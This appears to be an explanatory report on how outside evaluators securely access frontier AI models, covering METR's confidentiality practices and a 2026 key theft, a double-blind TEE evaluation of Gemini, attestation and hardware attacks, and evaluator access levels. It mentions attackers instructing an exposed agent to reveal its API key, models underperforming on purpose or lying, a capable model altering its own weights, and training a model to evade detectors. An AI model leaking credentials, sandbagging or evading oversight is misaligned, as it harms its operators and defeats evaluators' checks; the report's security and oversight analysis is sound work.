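Evaluators remember what they read at a company's offices after they leave, so their employer's confidentiality practices matter. METR's may matter more than most because it has agreements with two direct competitors. Its staff have seen measurements from Anthropic's training and will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

METR described its protections for confidential information in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and displays the level in the names of documents and chat channels, so that staff don't have to remember it. Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in private conversation. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

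Its list of easy mistakes includes showing a meeting title on the display outside a room, which can reveal which company METR is working with. Another is confirming that METR has no access to one model, which may reveal by elimination that it has access to another. The list also mentions poor soundproofing. This may be a current risk, since METR, as quoted by Gyges, says it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges uses this arrangement to question METR's independence, but it is also a confidentiality problem.

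METR's technical controls are stricter than those of many TREs. Staff can log in only with FIDO2, the standard behind most phishing-resistant keys, whereas NHS England's SDE uses six-digit codes. Most services also require a device that METR has approved. METR's computers run only permitted programs, and staff must use a special browser profile that allows only approved extensions, which reduces the risk that an extension will read a confidential page. METR says these measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. A Type I audit examines the design of controls on a particular date and gives little evidence of how well they work over time.

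### A stolen key worth $600,000 in credits

A month after METR published that account, attackers stole one of its API keys, which are passwords that programs use to send requests to a model. METR (2026) reports that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which was written largely by AI, silently switched the login off and left the server open to anyone for several days.

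The attackers told one of the agents to reveal its key. They also gave themselves a way back into the server, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing confidential.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing, and its staff were used to strange error messages. Its usage dashboard didn't show all users when requests were hitting their limits. Nobody was paying a bill, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. An AI company that monitors evaluators' traffic would face a similar problem, since evaluators test models in unusual ways and a theft could look like part of their work.

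The strict rules for METR's computers did not help because the key was on a machine that METR did not manage. This resembles the workaround breaches that Arenas and colleagues warned about. The researcher may not have broken a clear rule, since METR responded in part by clarifying its policy on putting credentials on outside machines. METR also introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an application online and added spending alerts where it could.

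In May, METR learned that another group was targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive results had ended up there. The attackers tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid a bounty for the report.

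METR turned off internal access to sensitive data and nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and hired a security lead. The incidents show that attackers will target an evaluator and that one forgotten server can undermine careful rules elsewhere, though they did not involve Anthropic's systems or anyone's model weights.

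### Why Anthropic might have chosen company equipment

The incidents at METR seem to suggest that Anthropic considered virtual desktops and decided that company laptops were safer, but they don't establish it. METR published its report on the incidents about six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and had already shown it to several AI companies. If evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment, Anthropic's confidential records don't have to pass through METR's servers, and the evaluators don't need a key that works from anywhere.

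But a virtual desktop on Anthropic's servers would have the same advantages. The incidents are a reason to keep the work off METR's systems, but not a reason to choose a laptop over a remote desktop. A company laptop may even be slightly worse in this respect, because it can store files locally unless the company prevents it.

Breadth of access is a better explanation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. To do that, evaluators have to read internal discussions, follow up on what they find and talk to the people involved. A TRE-style desktop contains the data and tools for one approved project, and evaluators who don't yet know what they are looking for can't easily define one in advance.

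Convenience probably played a part too. Anthropic already issued new staff with a standard set of an approved device, an account and a security key, and its systems recognised those devices. Giving six more people the same equipment would take much less work than building a separate virtual desktop service. Neither EconoTimes' account nor the pledge that Gyges quotes mentions virtual desktops, so Anthropic may never have compared them with laptops.

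Security seems a stronger motive at OpenAI, given that it screens staff, limits access and uses on-site devices. This suggests that OpenAI wanted evaluators in the building, but does not show that it considered a remote desktop and rejected it.

The two options can also be combined, because a company laptop controls which machine may connect and a virtual desktop controls where the confidential files stay. An evaluator could use the laptop to read internal documents and talk to staff, then open a virtual desktop on it for the few tests that need weights. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 relied mostly on documents and conversations, so it provides almost no evidence about how well a laptop alone would protect weights.

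## Testing a Gemini model in protected hardware, without a desktop

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic, on the company's equipment. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a different arrangement, in which two outside organisations tested one of its models without opening a session on the machine that held it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each sent its test questions into a sealed computer, and Google sent in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither side could see what the other had sent.

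A remote desktop protects the host's secrets but not the visitor's, because the host runs the server and can read whatever the visitor brings in. This rarely matters to a researcher who brings analysis code to a TRE, but it matters a lot to an evaluator whose test questions are secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, even by accident, the model may score well only because it has seen them before. In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report on the pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk but still require the evaluator to trust the company.

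### What the hardware guarantees

The sealed computer was a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called a secure enclave. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read its contents, and an outsider can verify the software it runs.

Encryption prevents the operator from reading the TEE's memory. Each time a TEE starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory. The key stays inside the chip and disappears when the TEE stops, so a cloud engineer who copied the memory would get scrambled data.

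Participants verify the system through attestation. As the software loads, the system calculates a fingerprint of each layer, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip signs a report of the fingerprints with a secret key derived from numbers built in at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. A participant also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The participant releases data only if every fingerprint matches the expected value.

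A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but the program could still be harmful. Participants therefore need to read its source code, and ideally rebuild it themselves to confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. The software must also have no way in or out that they haven't agreed to. An administrator who could log in might change the program after everyone had checked it, so Trask and colleagues call for an operating system with the screen, keyboard, mouse and SSH disabled, which rules out a remote desktop.

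### From submitted code to results

The pilot used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to coordinate the two sides. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps, one of them optional:

1. The company gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the test prompts and the code that administers them.
2. One side starts a TEE on a cloud machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. This side can switch the TEE off but has no other special power over it.
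3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks the software.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can first supply a fake model or fake test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secrets through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The TEE runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed should receive them.

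The review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list could include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. Software checks the hidden parts against the list. AVERI could then be confident, without learning how Gemini works, that Google's hidden code had no way to send the prompts out.

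This moves the main check to before the analysis. UK Biobank plans to inspect each file after a researcher has produced it, when someone may already have disguised the data. In the TEE, Google can refuse a program that would copy the weights into its results, and the evaluator cannot run a different one. The protection depends on the quality of the review, since a reviewer could miss a few lines of code that hide weights among ordinary measurements.

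### What AVERI and Singapore tested

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that the engineering consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The TEE ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

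Nobody published a score from the test. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned how the method works but nothing about the model's safety.

An earlier trial, in 2024, used substitutes for the confidential model and data. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Anthropic could also read the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the use of real confidential material on both sides as the main advance in 2026.

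The pilot was an easy case for protecting weights because AVERI only needed to send prompts and read answers. It could have done this through Google's ordinary online service, without access to the weights. The TEE's main benefit was keeping the prompts from Google. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about protecting weights when evaluators need to examine or change the model itself.

The model was also small and already public. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its family. The model had to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 1 terabyte of weights would need at least 13 such GPUs, with encrypted connections between them, and Trask and colleagues name this setup as the next step. They put the loss of computing speed at under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements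 in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than speed.

The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that mattered to AVERI:

- Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that Google could not replace with public ones in the time available. AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list, and accepted this.
- Google publishes the expected fingerprints for its operating system, and an outside party validates how Google builds it. But outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same fingerprints, because the process uses Google's private signing keys.
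- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is a little too strong. To see the prompts, Google would have had to misuse either code that AVERI could not inspect or its own control over the attestation. There is no sign that it did. AVERI still had to trust Google on both points, though much less than if it had sent the prompts through the ordinary service.

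Trask and colleagues also speculate that a TEE could help contain a highly capable model. They suggest that if the model altered its weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. This doesn't follow from the design they describe, because the system takes the fingerprints as the software loads, and a later change might not affect them. That is why they want remote logins disabled.

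### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken TEE protections many times. Some attacks use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, and a participant can refuse to send data to a chip whose attestation report shows outdated firmware.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, academic researchers recovered secrets from Intel and AMD TEEs by placing inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory. These secrets sometimes included the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report and trick a participant into sending data to an ordinary computer instead of a TEE. Manufacturers generally say their TEEs are not designed to withstand such attacks. Trask and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write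 that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

These attacks require physical access to the server, so it matters who owns the building. The usual argument for a TEE is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat the customer, and have little reason to. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. A physical attack by an insider at Google would mainly threaten AVERI's prompts, since Google already had the weights.

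If the TEE were moved to a neutral data centre, AVERI would no longer have to trust Google's buildings, but Google would have to trust somebody else's machines with its weights. Someone there with enough time might recover the whole model through a physical attack. A company would probably still want guards and its own staff around hardware holding weights that a state might want to steal.

### Which tests need a model's internals

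*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work. The table covers only access to the model. In the table, log-probabilities show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and gradients show how a small change to the model's internal numbers would affect its output.

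| Level | What evaluators can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, or black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Finds obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| AL2, or grey-box | Retrain the model on their own data, read log-probabilities, change how the model picks tokens and see how safety filters respond | Reveals abilities that the model normally withholds, and gives more precise measurements |
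| AL3, or white-box | Read and change activations, read gradients, retrain the model towards a goal they define and examine the safety filters directly | Finds hidden behaviour that may never appear in answers |

The AILuminate test needs only AL1. Log-probabilities help when the behaviour being tested is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read answers may need tens of thousands of attempts to measure it, but log-probabilities can give an estimate from far fewer. An evaluator can also use them to work out secret details of the model's structure, such as the width of its layers.

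An evaluator might retrain the model on a few hundred answered questions about a dangerous subject, then test whether its answers show much more knowledge of the subject than they did before. At AL2 the company can offer this as a service, in which the evaluator uploads the examples and then questions the retrained model. Retraining at AL3 is more flexible because the evaluator also defines what counts as success.

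Evaluators can use a model's activations to detect lying or deliberate underperformance. They can also change the activations while the model is working, to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which such methods revealed behaviour that prompting alone had not.

Charnock and colleagues point out that many of these functions, even at AL3, can run through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. They wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluators had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes tests, but give no examples. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI, which covers work on model internals, may provide a clearer test.

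A short evaluation period limits what evaluators can do, whatever their level of access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum even at AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### Measuring a model without reading its weights

Tlaie, one of Charnock's co-authors, argued in 2025 that tools such as TEEs could give evaluators deeper access without exposing sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues take up the idea but think the tools first need to handle large calculations more efficiently and become easier to operate. In the 2024 trial, for example, everyone involved had to be online at the same time.

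A more detailed proposal from 2026, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, combines TEEs with a standard set of measuring tools and a controlled way to release results. The tools, called an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, would give evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing its raw weights. For example, an evaluator could run a lie detector on the activations from one layer and receive only the detector's scores. The proposal is meant for problems that evaluators cannot reliably find by prompting, such as abilities that a model suppresses or dangerous knowledge that its developer only partly removed.

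The controlled exit is supposed to put a bound on what an evaluator can extract. The simplest such bound counts bits:

information extracted ≤ bits per result × number of results

Suppose a test uses 10,000 prompts and releases one yes-or-no answer for each. The results contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, whatever the evaluator's program does. Copying 1 terabyte of weights this way would take 800 million tests. If each answer were a four-byte score instead, a test would release 40 kilobytes, and copying the weights would take 25 million tests. Anthropic's cap on outgoing data is based on the same calculation, but a limit on results can be much tighter because it applies to one evaluator's work rather than a whole company's traffic.

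A bound like this holds only if the host counts all the information that leaves, including any carried by error messages or by the time a test takes to finish, since a program could encode data in either. The host also has to add up the results of repeated tests and of evaluators who might be working together. The TEE has to withstand attack, because someone who can read its memory can bypass the limit. Someone still has to review what the program measures, because a short secret can fit within the limit.

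The proposal describes three setups that divide trust differently between the participants, so that more companies might agree to take part. It rates the underlying hardware as ready for production use, which seems generous for weights that a state might want, given the attacks of 2025. The measuring tools are still only a design. The proposal recommends a small pilot facility as the next step.

### What the RUSI taskforce recommended

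The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together AI developers, evaluators and security experts to discuss how outsiders could work safely with closed models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the resulting framework, which draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The recommendations are the three authors' own, with input from the taskforce.

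The framework rates each kind of access against a list of threats. It rates the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for sending prompts, because someone could train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, since an attacker could remove its safety training or plant hidden behaviour. They describe the ratings as indicative. The danger of changes depends heavily on where the changed model is used. If the company gives evaluators a separate copy and deletes it afterwards, the changes never reach customers.

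For each threat, a table lists technical measures, working procedures and contract terms. These are the technical measures closest to the controls in a TRE:

| Threat | Technical measures |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | TEEs for access to weights, and environments that allow no exports |
| Stolen logins | MFA, hardware security keys and the minimum access needed for the work |
| Access that continues after the project | Credentials that expire automatically |
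| Accidental exposure | TEEs, tools that detect data leaving and secure environments for handling material |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all of these. They expect developers and evaluators to share other duties, such as reviewing session logs and closing accounts when a project ends. Expiring credentials take little effort and are a sensible precaution, because an evaluator's account is easy to forget once a short project is over. The table has no separate entry for tampering with a model, even though the framework rates write access as the greatest risk. The table mentions isolated environments for retraining only as a defence against attempts to bypass safety measures.

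The table names only MFA among the six main controls in a TRE. It leaves out virtual desktops, pixel-only streaming, clipboard blocks, IP allowlists and managed devices. This doesn't mean that the taskforce rejected them, because the table describes controls in more general terms. A company could, for example, build a no-export environment as a virtual desktop with a blocked clipboard. But Hurel and colleagues don't explain how to build one, so a developer looking for practical settings would learn more from the Data Safe Haven's documentation.

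The lack of managed devices is a more important gap, because attackers stole METR's key from a server that METR did not manage. The framework recommends assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, which might catch weak policies but could easily miss one researcher's private server.

### When a desktop is more useful

A TEE suits a test that the evaluator has already designed. Evaluators often have to discover what to test, and an interactive session is much better for that. Suppose an evaluator trains a detector for deliberate underperformance and it scores well. They then look at individual cases and realise that the detector is responding to prompt length. They balance the lengths, try a different layer, notice an odd group of answers and write a new program to examine it, which they could not have described at the start.

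Under the pilot's procedure, both sides must approve each new program. If each review took one working day, 20 revisions would use up the 20 days in the EU's code. Practising on a fake model would catch ordinary programming errors, but the fake would not have the odd behaviour the evaluator is trying to understand. Debugging is also harder when the evaluator can't see the data that caused an error, and a detailed error message might reveal something secret.

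Standard measuring tools would reduce the delay, since the company could approve them once and let evaluators combine them freely. But they would work best for questions their designers had anticipated. Research on how models work changes quickly, and an evaluator with a new method might have to wait for someone to add it.

Apollo Research's July 2026 proposal for examining training runs is closer to a remote session. Evaluators would query checkpoints and read large amounts of the model's written reasoning. MINT Research reports that they would work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave. They could follow up on whatever they found, but the developer could watch them do it.

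An evaluator could use both methods, first exploring the model and developing a detector on a virtual desktop, with prompts they don't mind the company seeing. Once the program was stable, both sides could review it and run it in a TEE on a secret set of prompts. The company wouldn't know these prompts, but it would know how the test worked and could train the model to evade that kind of detector. The evaluator would therefore need to run the secret test soon after the exploratory work, on the same version of the model.
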